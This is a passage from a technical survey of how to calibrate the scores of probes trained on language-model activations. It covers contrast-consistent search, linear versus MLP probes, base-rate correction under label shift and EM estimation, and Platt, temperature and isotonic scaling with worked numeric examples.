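Unsupervised contrast-based probes don't use truth labels at all. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method of Burns and colleagues that Marks and Tegmark also tested, takes pairs of statements with opposite truth values, such as a sentence and its negation. If the probe gives them scores p⁺ and p⁻, the loss is

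(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss pushes the scores of the two statements to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Scoring both statements at 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, while scoring one at 1 and the other at 0 gives no loss, even if the probe has swapped the true and false statements. The loss therefore favours extreme scores regardless of how often they are right. A user needs at least a few labels to find out which end of the scale means "true", and many more to calibrate the scores.

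Small neural networks (often called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) transform the activations before computing a logit. Log loss pushes their logits toward the same scale as those of logistic regression, but MLPs have more ways to fit the training labels perfectly, so the penalty and the stopping rule matter even more.

The training labels can also limit how extreme the scores become. If a training target is 0.6 instead of 0 or 1, the best logit for that example is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and a larger one increases the loss. Graded targets therefore keep the weights finite even when the probe can fit every example. The score then estimates whatever the target measures. *Clustered Self-Assessment* trains one probe on a measure of the model's uncertainty, so its score estimates that measure rather than the chance that an answer is right.

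### Linear probes and neural networks compared

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* compares four kinds of correctness probe, trained on 600 questions in each of three domains and tested on 400 others. The figures below are the ECEs, averaged over five models, for probes that read the activations after the model has answered.

| Probe | Factual recall | Logic | Mathematics |
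|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.104 | 0.153 | 0.224 |
| Ridge regression | 0.222 | 0.263 | 0.332 |
| MLP, 1 layer | 0.331 | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| MLP, 2 layers | 0.392 | 0.401 | 0.478 |

A perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.05 with this many test questions, so sampling error can't explain the differences. The order was similar for probes that read the activations before the answer. The paper attributes the MLPs' poor results to overfitting, which is plausible with only 600 examples.

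However, the MLPs seem to have had a worse problem than weights that were too large. If a probe gives every answer a score of 0 or 1, its ECE equals its error rate. An ECE of 0.48 from overconfidence therefore means the probe was wrong at least 48 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. Stretching the scores of a reasonably accurate probe wouldn't produce an ECE that high. The comparison is good evidence against training MLPs this way on 600 examples, but weaker evidence against MLPs in general.

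The paper also trains probes to predict, from activations before the answer, the score that a correctness probe would give afterwards. With these graded targets, ridge regression had a lower ECE than logistic regression in all three domains, including 0.121 against 0.183 on factual recall.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found that the MLP was slightly better calibrated than the linear probe. Their probes read the middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B at the last token of each answer, and the MLP had two hidden layers, with 256 and 64 units. Before any correction, the MLP had a lower ECE (0.125 against 0.141) but a slightly worse Brier score (0.202 against 0.198). After Platt scaling, it still had the lower ECE (0.039 against 0.072) and the worse Brier score (0.196 against 0.184). Since the Brier score also measures how well a probe separates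 right answers from wrong ones, the linear probe was probably better at that, even though its scores matched the observed frequencies less closely.

Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe with many weights can still be well calibrated. They trained probes to predict whether a forecasting model's answers would be right, using one answer to each of roughly 47,000 questions. An attention probe takes a weighted average of the activations over all tokens and has two weights per activation. A covariance probe multiplies pairs of weighted sums and averages the products, and their version has 128 weights per activation. Both kinds ranked answers about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident and the covariance probes were much better calibrated. The covariance probe they chose had an ECE of 0.044 and an AUROC of 0.756.

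They argue that keeping the version of a probe with the lowest validation loss makes its raw scores calibrated without a later correction. This rule is not sufficient, because their attention probes followed it and were still overconfident. The difference between the two kinds of probe may also not hold across models. On another model, GLM-4.5-Air, their attention probe had an ECE of 0.102, close to the lowest they found for that model, which was 0.097 from a linear probe.

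Most other comparisons concern ranking. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) finds that linear and MLP probes differ by at most 0.01 in AUROC across 12 combinations of model and dataset. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports no difference in performance between linear probes and two-layer MLPs. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), a search over network sizes often selected probes with no hidden layer, and the resulting probes had ECEs below 0.1 on data like their training data. *Thought calibration* (2025) uses linear probes partly to avoid overfitting.

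The main exception is models that reason at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* reports an AUROC of 0.76 for an MLP and 0.64 for a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort. But when the probes predicted the model's success rate instead of a single right-or-wrong outcome, the MLPs deteriorated more than the linear probes at high reasoning effort.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) compares probes that predict a continuous value from the activations of Qwen3-4B, and which probe is better depends on the measure. Ridge regression has an average error of 0.124 and a correlation of 0.834 with the true values. The best of seven MLPs has a lower average error, 0.117, but also a lower correlation, 0.801. Average error depends on the scale of the predictions, but multiplying them by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation.

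### Choices that change the scores but hardly change AUROC

The effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation is multiplied by 10, a weight vector a tenth as long gives the same logits, and its squared length is 100 times smaller. A probe trained with C = 1 on the scaled activations therefore gives the same scores as one trained with C = 100 on the original activations. Activations usually grow larger in later layers, so the same C can give more extreme scores there.

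Many researchers, including those behind *Masked by Consensus*, therefore standardize the activations by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *Future Confidence Distillation* does this too, then reduces the activations to the 128 directions in which they vary most and fits a logistic regression with the default penalty. The reduction helps because it leaves fewer weights than training examples. But the leading directions have variances well above 1, so the penalty on them is weaker than it would be if each direction were rescaled to a variance of 1. With 600 training examples, d/n is 128/600 = 0.21, a ratio at which Bai and colleagues found clear overconfidence without a penalty.

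The choice of layer can change calibration considerably, even when it barely changes AUROC. In the same paper, a probe on Qwen3-14B's activations after factual answers has an ECE of 0.09 at layer 16 and 0.16 at layer 32, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78. On logic questions, a researcher who chose the layer with the highest AUROC would also get the highest ECE of the four layers tested. Layer 32 has an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.78 and 0.17 at layer 16.

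The spread of scores matters when a study uses the scores themselves. *LUMOS* picks the layer with the best AUROC and reports the average score of correct answers as a measure of how much a model knows. If every correct answer had a logit of 1, the average score would be 0.73, and doubling the probe's weights would raise it to 0.88 without changing the model's knowledge or the AUROC. A difference between two models' averages could therefore come partly from the lengths of their probes' weight vectors. The best cut-off can also vary widely. In the medical study *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across writing styles for a single model.

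Choosing by ECE also has problems. Sarfati and colleagues point out that a probe that barely distinguishes right from wrong can easily have a low ECE, so they prefer the Brier score as a summary. *Future Confidence Distillation* picks layers by ECE on a tenth of the training questions (108 in its standard setup). With that few questions, even a perfectly calibrated probe with evenly spread scores would have an expected ECE of about 0.10, so one layer can easily score better than another by chance.

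Validation log loss is a better criterion for choosing the penalty because it depends on both the direction and the length of w. If rescaling the logits cannot lower the log loss on validation data, the calibration slope there is 1, at least when the fitted line passes through zero. But λ also changes the direction of w. With few examples, a strong penalty may give the best direction but leave w too short, and the λ with the lowest loss is a compromise between the two. A researcher can avoid this compromise by choosing the penalty first and then setting the length on held-out labels. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Platt scaling sets the length correctly as the held-out set grows.

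## Class balance and the base rate of correct answers

Regularization and the type of probe mostly affect how spread out the scores are, while the constant b affects how high they are overall. The value of b depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of positive examples in the training data. Logistic regression usually doesn't penalize b, so the best b makes the average training score equal to the base rate. Otherwise, a small change in b would lower the loss. If a model got 70 percent of the training questions right, the correctness probe's average score on those questions is 0.70. The probe then uses the same b on a dataset where the model gets 20 percent right.

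### Deriving the correction

Let π be the base rate of right answers in the training data and h the activation vector for one answer. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is right are

P(right | h) / P(wrong | h) = [P(h | right) / P(h | wrong)] × [π / (1 − π)]

Taking logarithms gives

log-odds = log [P(h | right) / P(h | wrong)] + logit(π)

The first term measures how much more typical the activations are of right answers than of wrong ones. The term logit(π) is the same for every answer, so in a linear probe whose logits equal the true log-odds, it is part of b. Under label shift, the activations within each class keep the same distribution and only logit(π) has to change. If the new base rate is π′, then

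new logit = old logit + logit(π′) − logit(π)

Suppose a probe trained on balanced data gives an answer a score of 0.8, which is a logit of 1.386. The old base rate contributes logit(0.5) = 0. If 20 percent of the answers in the new data are right, the correction adds logit(0.2) = −1.386, so the new logit is 0 and the score is 0.5. If 90 percent are right, the new logit is 1.386 + 2.197 = 3.583 and the score is 0.97. Flores and colleagues write the correction as a multiplication of odds, which is easier to do by hand. The probe's odds of 4 to 1 are multiplied by 1/4 at the 20 percent base rate, giving 1 to 1, and by 9 at the 90 percent base rate, giving 36 to 1.

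Counting cases gives the same results. Suppose a probe assigns a score of 0.8 to 80 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of incorrect ones, and 0.2 to the rest.

| Base rate of right answers | Share right at score 0.8 | Share right at score 0.2 | ECE of uncorrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers are right, 160 right answers and 160 wrong ones score 0.8. The AUROC is 0.80 in every row, so a study that reported only ranking would show no difference between the rows.

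The formula is exact only if the old logits were calibrated, as *The Null Token Knows* (2026) points out in work on speech recognition and translation. Suppose a probe's logits are twice as large as they should be, so that an answer with an 80 percent chance of being right scores 0.94. If the base rate drops from 50 to 20 percent, the answer's real chance of being right falls to 50 percent, but the formula gives 0.80.

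Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-means probe has no fitted bias term to account for the base rate. If a researcher centres the activations on the average of all training statements, and 80 percent of those are true, the centre lies much closer to the average true statement than to the average false one. A statement halfway between the two class averages then scores below 0.5. If both classes have the same symmetric spread, that statement's probability of being true is 0.8, so the imbalance lowers the score when it should raise it.

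### Why correctness probes are more exposed

The base rate for a truth probe depends only on the choice of statements. For example, joining two independent statements with "and" makes a true result rarer. For a correctness probe, the base rate changes with the difficulty of the questions and the model answering them. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* trains probes on the intermediate answers that models reach while reasoning. In its training data, the share of correct answers ranges from 21 percent for a small model on logic puzzles to 84 percent for larger models on school mathematics. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, it is 26 percent for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 55 percent for one with 32 billion.

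The base rate of correct answers can vary nearly as much within a single dataset. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. It answered 62 percent of the well-known ones correctly, 33 percent of the obscure ones, and 20 percent of those about events after its training data ended. If the change from the well-known questions to the post-training ones were pure label shift, a score of 0.8 that was calibrated on the well-known questions would have to be lowered to 0.37 to be calibrated on the post-training ones.

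But the shift may not be label shift, and then the formula can make calibration worse. Xi and colleagues' trivia probe stayed calibrated on EntityQuestions when the model's accuracy fell from 73 to 27 percent. Applying the formula there would subtract 2.0 from every logit and turn a calibrated 0.5 into 0.12, because the probe's outputs already reflect the harder questions and the formula would adjust for them again.

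Kazei's results suggest that this could be common. On all 784 questions, the correctness probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor that used the question's text, domain and category instead of activations, and the difference was within the noise. On the obscure questions, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than that predictor. A probe that mostly detects the type of question will automatically give lower scores on average when hard questions become more common.

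*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* has examples of both outcomes. With one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, had an ECE of 0.08 on the logic puzzles. About 77 percent of intermediate answers were right on MATH, and about 45 percent on the puzzles. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the base rate, so the average score must have dropped to about 0.53 or less without any correction. On AIME, the same probe's ECE was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME, while its AUROC was only 0.04 lower. The paper's other figures imply that only about 12 percent of the AIME test answers were right. This drop in base rate probably explains a large part of the error, but the test had only 30 problems, and a probe trained on the logic puzzles did slightly worse (0.31) even though its training base rate was much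 lower than the MATH probe's.

A safer way to use a known base rate is to choose the constant that makes the average corrected score equal to it. Under pure label shift, with scores that were calibrated before, this gives the same constant as the formula. On EntityQuestions it would give almost zero, which is also right. It still fixes only the average, and someone has to know the base rate. (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* uses a known base rate in a similar way to repair the cut-off in a model's own yes/no answers.)

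### Balancing, weighting and discarding data

Researchers often balance a training set by discarding examples of the larger class or by weighting the two classes differently in the loss. Either way, the probe learns scores calibrated for a base rate of 50 percent. Weighting each correct answer by k in the log loss multiplies the odds given by the best score by k, which adds log k to every logit. If 80 percent of the answers are correct, balancing means k = 1/4, and an answer with an 80 percent chance of being correct scores 0.5. Subtracting log k from the logits undoes this shift without new labels.

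The weights in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* show how this can go unnoticed. The loss first balances the classes and then multiplies the weight of right answers by a factor α, which the authors tuned by searching for accurate probes. After balancing, the effective odds of a right answer are simply α, so the effective base rate is α/(1 + α). For the 8-billion-parameter model, the search picked these values:

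| Training data | α | Effective base rate | Actual base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.0 | 75% | 71% |
| MATH | 2.0 | 67% | 77% |
| AIME | 0.3 | 23% | 35% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.7 | 41% | 44% |

So the tuning mostly reversed the balancing, which helps explain why these probes had ECEs of 0.10 or less on data like their training data. With α fixed at 1, the MATH probe would have learned scores suited to a base rate of 50 percent instead of 77 percent.

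With more than two classes, the equivalent correction divides each probability by its class's frequency in the training data and rescales the results to add up to 1. *To Add or Not to Add* (2026) does this with a linear probe that checks the labels of images. Without the correction, the probe gave too little probability to correct labels from rare classes. The purpose here is to remove the base rate, so that a label doesn't look suspicious just because its class is rare.

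Some ways of balancing classes are harder to reverse. SMOTE, a popular method, adds artificial examples of the smaller class by interpolating between real ones. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied prior correction to tree-based classifiers trained this way, and their ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Prior correction assumes that balancing changes only the base rate, but SMOTE had also changed the distribution within the smaller class. A correction fitted on held-out labels reduced the ECE to 0.026 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.835.

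Discarding examples can also hurt ranking. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares balanced training sets with ones that keep many extra negatives, on spam detection and on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Keeping the negatives raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average with 1 to 10 positives, but made almost no difference with 50 to 150. On spam from a different source, the probes trained on imbalanced sets found slightly fewer of the positives, as a lower base rate in b would produce at a fixed cut-off. Since b is easy to correct afterwards, there's little reason to discard negatives when positives are scarce.

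If the training and test sets are both half positive, the probe is in the middle row of the earlier table, where the ECE is zero, so the test does not reveal the miscalibration in the other two rows. A better test would draw right and wrong answers from the same graded set in different proportions and report ECE at each base rate, before and after correction. This would take little compute because the model would not have to generate new answers, but no published study seems to have done it for correctness probes. Kazei refit probes on 30 random subsamples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but to compare their accuracy with that of the question-based predictors, not to measure calibration. Resampling within each class guarantees label shift, but a change to new questions may not be label shift, so the test would not show whether the correction works on new questions.

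### Estimating an unknown base rate

Often nobody has graded any of the new answers, so π′ is unknown. The average uncorrected score is a poor estimate of it, because the scores still reflect the old base rate of 50 percent, which pulls the average towards 0.5. In the earlier example with a base rate of 20 percent, 32 percent of the answers score 0.8 and 68 percent score 0.2, for an average of 0.39.

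Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method in 2002 that uses expectation maximization (EM). It starts with the old base rate as the estimate of π′ and repeats two steps:

1. Correct every score with the formula, using the current estimate of π′.
2. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.

In the example, the estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.39, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.26, and eventually settles at 0.20. The method then returns the base rate and the corrected scores.

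Another approach uses the probe's error rates. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe in the example accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Under label shift these rates stay the same, so

share accepted = 0.8 × π′ + 0.2 × (1 − π′)

The probe accepts 32 percent of the new answers, which gives π′ = (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.20. Moreo traces this method to work on estimating class frequencies, where it is called "adjusted classify and count", and notes that machine learning researchers later rediscovered it as black-box shift estimation. The method doesn't need calibrated scores, only error rates measured on held-out data that resembles the training data. But if the probe is weak, the denominator is small and magnifies errors. If the probe accepted 60 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of incorrect ones, a 3-point error in the share accepted would become a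 15-point error in the base rate.

EM depends more on calibration, and a test outside probing gives some idea of how much that matters. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) studied models that choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. They resampled five labelled test sets so that the class frequencies changed but the texts within each class did not, which makes the label-shift assumption true by design. One of the models, a commercial system called Jev, has no training set for these tasks, so it has no known base rate. As a substitute, they used Jev's average prediction on separate data from before the shift, which requires no labels.

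Across 50 shifted class distributions, EM lowered Jev's ECE by only 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, and had no statistically significant effect on the other three datasets. In a larger set of simulated shifts on hate speech, EM alone lowered Jev's average ECE from 0.271 to 0.254, while fitting a correction on labelled data before applying EM lowered it to 0.071. Jev's ECE on that dataset was already 0.279 without any shift, so most of the error was unrelated to class frequencies, and EM, which adjusts only for those, couldn't remove it.

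They also tried starting EM from the real class frequencies. On financial sentiment and hate speech, this gave every model that hadn't trained on the task a higher ECE than no correction. The formula has to remove the base rate built into the scores, which can differ from the real one. About 60 percent of the financial sentences were neutral, but Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of only 41 percent, so dividing by the real frequency removed a larger base rate than the scores contained. The same mistake is easy to make with a probe trained on weighted classes, where π in the formula is the weighted base rate rather than the share of correct answers in the original data.

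### When the activations move too

Both methods infer the base rate from the new scores, so they can't distinguish a drop in the share of right answers from a drop in their scores. Suppose half of the new answers are right, as in training, but the probe now gives 0.8 to only 60 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. Then 35 percent of all answers get 0.8, and both methods put the base rate at 25 percent. The correction lowers 0.8 to 0.57, but 86 percent of the answers with that score are right, so the uncorrected score was much closer.

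Harder questions are likely to cause this kind of movement. When a model gets a hard question right, it has more often guessed or worked through uncertain steps, so the activations may look more like those behind a wrong answer. But the scores can also fall on questions the model finds easy, as they did when Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe to MATH-500. EM would have lowered the estimated base rate there, even though the estimate needed to rise.

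Ben-Ami and colleagues had the opposite problem with their probe for whether a video clip contains the evidence needed to answer a question. In the training data, 69 percent of clips contained the evidence, but when they applied the probe unchanged to another benchmark, OVO-Bench, only 13 percent did. The probe still ranked clips fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself. But its average score was 0.94 and its ECE was 0.81. Pure label shift would have lowered the average score, because clips without the evidence tend to score lower and were now far more common. The distribution of activations within the classes must therefore have changed too, and EM would have raised the estimated base rate above 69 percent. Even with both true base rates, the formula would only reduce a score of 0.94 to 0.51, while at most 17 percent of the clips that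 scored above 0.9 contained the evidence.

Labels from the new data can fix the constant whatever caused the error. Ben-Ami and colleagues kept the probe's weights and refitted only its cut-off, using eight labelled videos from each new dataset. In seven test settings with base rates from 13 to 29 percent, the old cut-off was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than an oracle cut-off, the best one that a researcher could choose knowing every label. The eight videos closed about 93 percent of that gap. (One video yields many clips, so on OVO-Bench eight videos supply roughly 750 labelled examples.)

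However, the improvement is weak evidence that the scores are good. On OVO-Bench, fitting a new constant raised accuracy from 13.8 to 86.5 percent, but always answering "no evidence" would get 86.9 percent, and the oracle cut-off got 86.8. Accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, since a cut-off can be in the right place while the scores on either side of it are far from the observed frequencies.

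In five other settings, where exactly half of the examples were positive, the old cut-off was less than one point worse than the oracle. The same repair lowered accuracy in these settings, presumably because a cut-off fitted on eight videos is noisy and there was almost nothing to gain. Ben-Ami and colleagues note that a user has to know the new base rate to tell which situation applies, and may not know it.

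## Correcting scores with held-out labels

A researcher can correct a probe's scores using labelled cases that the probe was not trained on. They run the trained probe on these cases and use the labels to fit a function that converts its original scores into corrected ones. The probe's weights don't change. The cases have to be new to the probe because a probe that separates its training data perfectly makes no errors there, so a correction fitted on that data would push the scores even closer to 0 and 1.

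### Three methods on the same five scores

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number T. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by a slope and adds a constant. Both methods usually fit these values by minimizing log loss on the held-out cases. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the labels. The data determine the number of steps, up to one per distinct score.

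Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correctness probe only ever gives five scores, and that the held-out set has 20 graded answers at each.

| Raw score | Right answers out of 20 | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.275 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.275 |
| 0.80 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

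The best temperature is 1.97, which roughly halves the logits and pulls the scores towards 0.5. A score of 0.5 has a logit of zero, so no temperature can change it. The average score stays at 0.50 even though only 40 of the 100 answers are right. Temperature scaling can correct scores that are too extreme or too close to 0.5, but not scores that are too high or too low overall.

Platt scaling fits a slope of 0.54 and a constant of −0.52. The constant lowers the average score to 0.40, and the corrected score crosses 0.5 at a raw score of about 0.73. Platt scaling can correct for a wrong base rate as well as a weight vector of the wrong length. But the correction is a straight line on the logit scale, so it can't fully fix scores that are accurate at the bottom and too high at the top.

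Isotonic regression starts with the observed frequencies and merges neighbouring groups when the frequency falls as the score rises. Answers with a score of 0.20 were right 6 times out of 20 and answers with a score of 0.50 only 5 times out of 20, so both groups get 11/40 = 0.275. This method can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores if it has enough data, but with little data it fits noise. The difference between 6 and 5 could easily be chance, yet the corrected scores no longer distinguish the two groups. If the three highest-scoring held-out answers are all right, they get a score of 1, and this would happen about half the time even if such answers were right only 80 percent of the time. Mishra and colleagues fitted both methods on small sets of medical statements, and the mean ECE was 0.234 after isotonic regression and 0.135 after Platt scaling.

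None of the methods can fix a ranking that is right for some cases and wrong for others, as can happen with the "larger than" and "smaller than" statements that Marks and Tegmark plotted. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope, preserve the order of the scores. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two scores.

The one exception is a ranking that is backwards throughout, which Platt scaling can reverse with a negative slope. Shi and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the entropy of a model's sampled answers, and its ECE fell from 0.629 to 0.025. The fitted slope was presumably negative, since entropy rises as the answers disagree more. Isotonic regression would give every case in a reversed ranking the same score, the base rate.

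### Choosing the penalty first and the scale afterwards

If a researcher plans to correct the scale anyway, it shouldn't influence the choice of penalty. Berta and colleagues base their method, "refine, then calibrate", on this argument. A held-out correction can remove much of the calibration error in the log loss but none of the refinement error, so choosing the penalty by validation log loss means accepting worse refinement to improve calibration that is easy to fix later.

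For example, suppose temperature scaling lowers the validation log loss from 0.52 to 0.50 with a weak penalty, and from 0.55 to 0.47 with a strong one. The usual rule is to choose the penalty with the lower loss before scaling, which is the weak one. Berta and colleagues would compare the losses after scaling and choose the strong one, whose weight vector has a better direction but the wrong length.

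They prove that this works in a simple model where the two classes are equally common and their activations follow normal distributions with the same spread. In this model, refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector w. For any direction better than guessing, some length of w makes calibration error exactly zero, and temperature scaling can find that length. If the classes are unequal or the data are off-centre, the correction also needs a constant, as in Platt scaling.

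The benefit depends on how far apart the two best penalties are. In one simulation with 2,000 examples and 1,000 features, the theory predicts that choosing the penalty by refinement lowers the final log loss by 2 percent. The largest gain across the settings explored was 25 percent. Calibration error usually reached its minimum first when most features were about equally informative, and refinement error did so first when a few good features were hidden among many bad ones. It isn't obvious which case better describes a language model's activations.

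Berta and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and 196 tabular datasets, where it usually lowered the loss on datasets with at least 10,000 cases but gave noisier results on small ones. Many probe studies have only a few hundred validation cases, so a penalty can have the lowest loss after temperature scaling by chance. Berta and colleagues suggest cross-validation as one remedy. Choosing by validation accuracy also ignores the scale, but it often led to poor log loss on the tabular data.

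### What is proved about Platt scaling

*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* proves that Platt scaling, which fits only two numbers, can correct a probe with thousands of weights and too few training examples under certain assumptions. The inputs must follow a normal distribution, and the chance of a positive label must depend on a single weighted sum of them, w*·x, through a probit curve (the cumulative curve of the normal distribution). Platt scaling must also use this curve in place of the sigmoid.

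As the held-out set grows without limit, the corrected scores become calibrated. They also get as close to the true probabilities, on average, as any function of the probe's logit can, whether distance is measured by squared error or by KL divergence, which corresponds to log loss.

In the proof, the angle between w and w* means that cases with the same fitted logit have true logits normally distributed around their average. Averaging a probit over that distribution gives another probit with a gentler slope, so a slope and a constant are enough to describe the result. Ordinary probes use a sigmoid, and the average of a sigmoid is very close to a sigmoid but not exactly one, so the guarantee is only approximate for them.

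The paper's simulation used a sigmoid, with 1,000 training examples and 2,000 inputs. With a large held-out set, Platt scaling gave a slope of 0.34 and a constant of −0.15, close to the 0.30 and −0.16 that the theory predicts. With 100 held-out labels, the scores were still visibly miscalibrated. Simulations with some non-normal inputs gave similar results, but the guarantee applies only when later cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

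### Two probes before and after correction

Shi and colleagues report ECEs and Brier scores for their linear and MLP probes, which can be used to check how much calibration error Platt scaling removed. Platt scaling doesn't change refinement error, so any drop in the Brier score comes from better calibration. ECE averages the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, while the calibration part of the Brier score averages the squared gap, so that part is at least the square of the ECE. The linear probe's ECE fell from 0.141 to 0.072, so this minimum fell from 0.020 to 0.005. The difference of 0.015 is close to the 0.014 drop in its Brier score. For the MLP, the minimum also fell by 0.014, but the Brier score fell by only 0.006. Either sampling noise inflated the MLP's raw ECE, or its corrected ECE of 0.039 misses errors that cancel within bins.

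Pooling datasets can also make a correction look better than it is, because scores that are too high on one dataset and too low on another can cancel out. Shi and colleagues fitted corrections on pooled datasets for several confidence measures based on model outputs. The ECE fell to between 0.04 and 0.09 on the pooled test data, but stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 within individual datasets. The same could be true of the probes, in which case the pooled ECE could understate the error for someone using a probe on a single kind of question.

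Another approach aims for calibration during training. *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* (Berkowitz et al., 2025) presents PING, a framework that trains small probes on a frozen model's activations to answer questions directly. The probes' ECE was up to 96 percent lower than that of the model's generated answers. Because this compares probes with a different source of answers, it doesn't show how much the training method helped.

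Mishra and colleagues describe PING as training jointly for prediction and calibration. The documentation for the accompanying software, Tatonetti Lab's *Pingkit*, lists ordinary log loss as the default and no separate calibration term. Log loss already rewards both calibration and refinement, so PING's training may be little more "joint" than logistic regression's. The software also limits the network's size according to the number of training examples and stops training early, both of which should reduce overconfidence. By default, though, the stopping point is based on AUROC, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

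### When the correction outlives a shift

A correction fitted on the original data remains valid if answers with a given raw score are right as often on the new data as before. This can hold even when the base rate changes a great deal, as it did when Xi and colleagues applied their trivia probe to EntityQuestions. Sarfati and colleagues had more mixed results with their forecasting probe, whose scale came from training and early stopping on the original data. Its ECE was 0.044 on that data, 0.064 on questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera.

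Under label shift, the constant in Platt scaling is wrong because it includes the old base rate, but the slope is still right, so prior correction can repair the scores. Prior correction requires calibrated logits, so it is more reliable after Platt scaling.

Covariate shift can make the slope wrong too, even if the relation between activations and truth stays the same. Suppose the fitted logit is the true logit plus an unrelated error that the probe picked up from noise in its training labels. If the true logit has a variance of 4 and the error has a variance of 1, the right slope is about 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. On new material, activations might vary more in the directions that produce the error, raising its variance to 4. The right slope is then about 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5, so the old correction still helps but is too weak, and statements with a corrected score of 0.90 are true only about 80% of the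 time.

A temperature fitted on the original data makes calibration worse on new data that need no correction or the opposite one. If a temperature of 2 is right for the original data but the raw scores are already calibrated on the new data, an accurate 0.90 becomes 0.75. If the raw scores are underconfident on the new data, the same temperature makes them more underconfident. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail* reports that two of three models that outline tumours on medical scans were overconfident on one dataset and underconfident on another. A temperature fitted on the first dataset would have increased the calibration error on the second.

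### How many new labels a refit needs

Refitting on new labels removes the old correction's error but adds sampling error, so it pays only if the first is larger. For the constant alone, a standard approximation gives the break-even point. A constant that is wrong by δ logits adds about ½ × v × δ² to the log loss, where v is the average of p(1 − p), and estimating a new constant from n labels adds about 1/(2n). With v = 0.2, the two are equal at

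n = 5 / δ²

If the constant is off by 1, which turns a true probability of 0.50 into 0.73, it takes about five labels to break even. If it is off by 0.2, which turns 0.50 into 0.55, it takes about 125. This fits the results of Ben-Ami and colleagues, who found that refitting cut-offs on eight labelled videos helped a great deal where the old cut-off was badly wrong and made results slightly worse where it was nearly right.

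Correcting scores precisely takes more labels than breaking even. In the example with five scores, 100 labels still leave a 95 percent interval of about 0.27 to 0.49 for the score that replaces 0.50. Estimating that score to within 0.05 takes about 500 labels, even if the slope is already known. With fewer than about 50 labels, it is usually safer to keep the old slope and refit only the constant. The probe may happen to separate a handful of labels perfectly, and the best-fitting Platt slope is then infinite.

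*Optimal and Provable Calibration* fits linear classifiers on embeddings, which are activations from frozen networks, corrects them with 100 or 500 held-out labels, and reports their expected calibration error (ECE). Its measurements involve no distribution shift.

| Embeddings | Raw | Platt, 100 | Isotonic, 100 | Platt, 500 | Isotonic, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
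| Text | 0.139 | 0.093 | 0.111 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| Molecules | 0.139 | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.029 |

A hundred labels removed most of the error for images and molecules but only a third of it for text, the closest case to a language model probe. The comparison favours Platt scaling because the simulated labels came from a sigmoid, so the true relation had nearly the shape that Platt scaling assumes. On real labels with a more irregular relation, isotonic regression might overtake Platt scaling as the held-out set grows.

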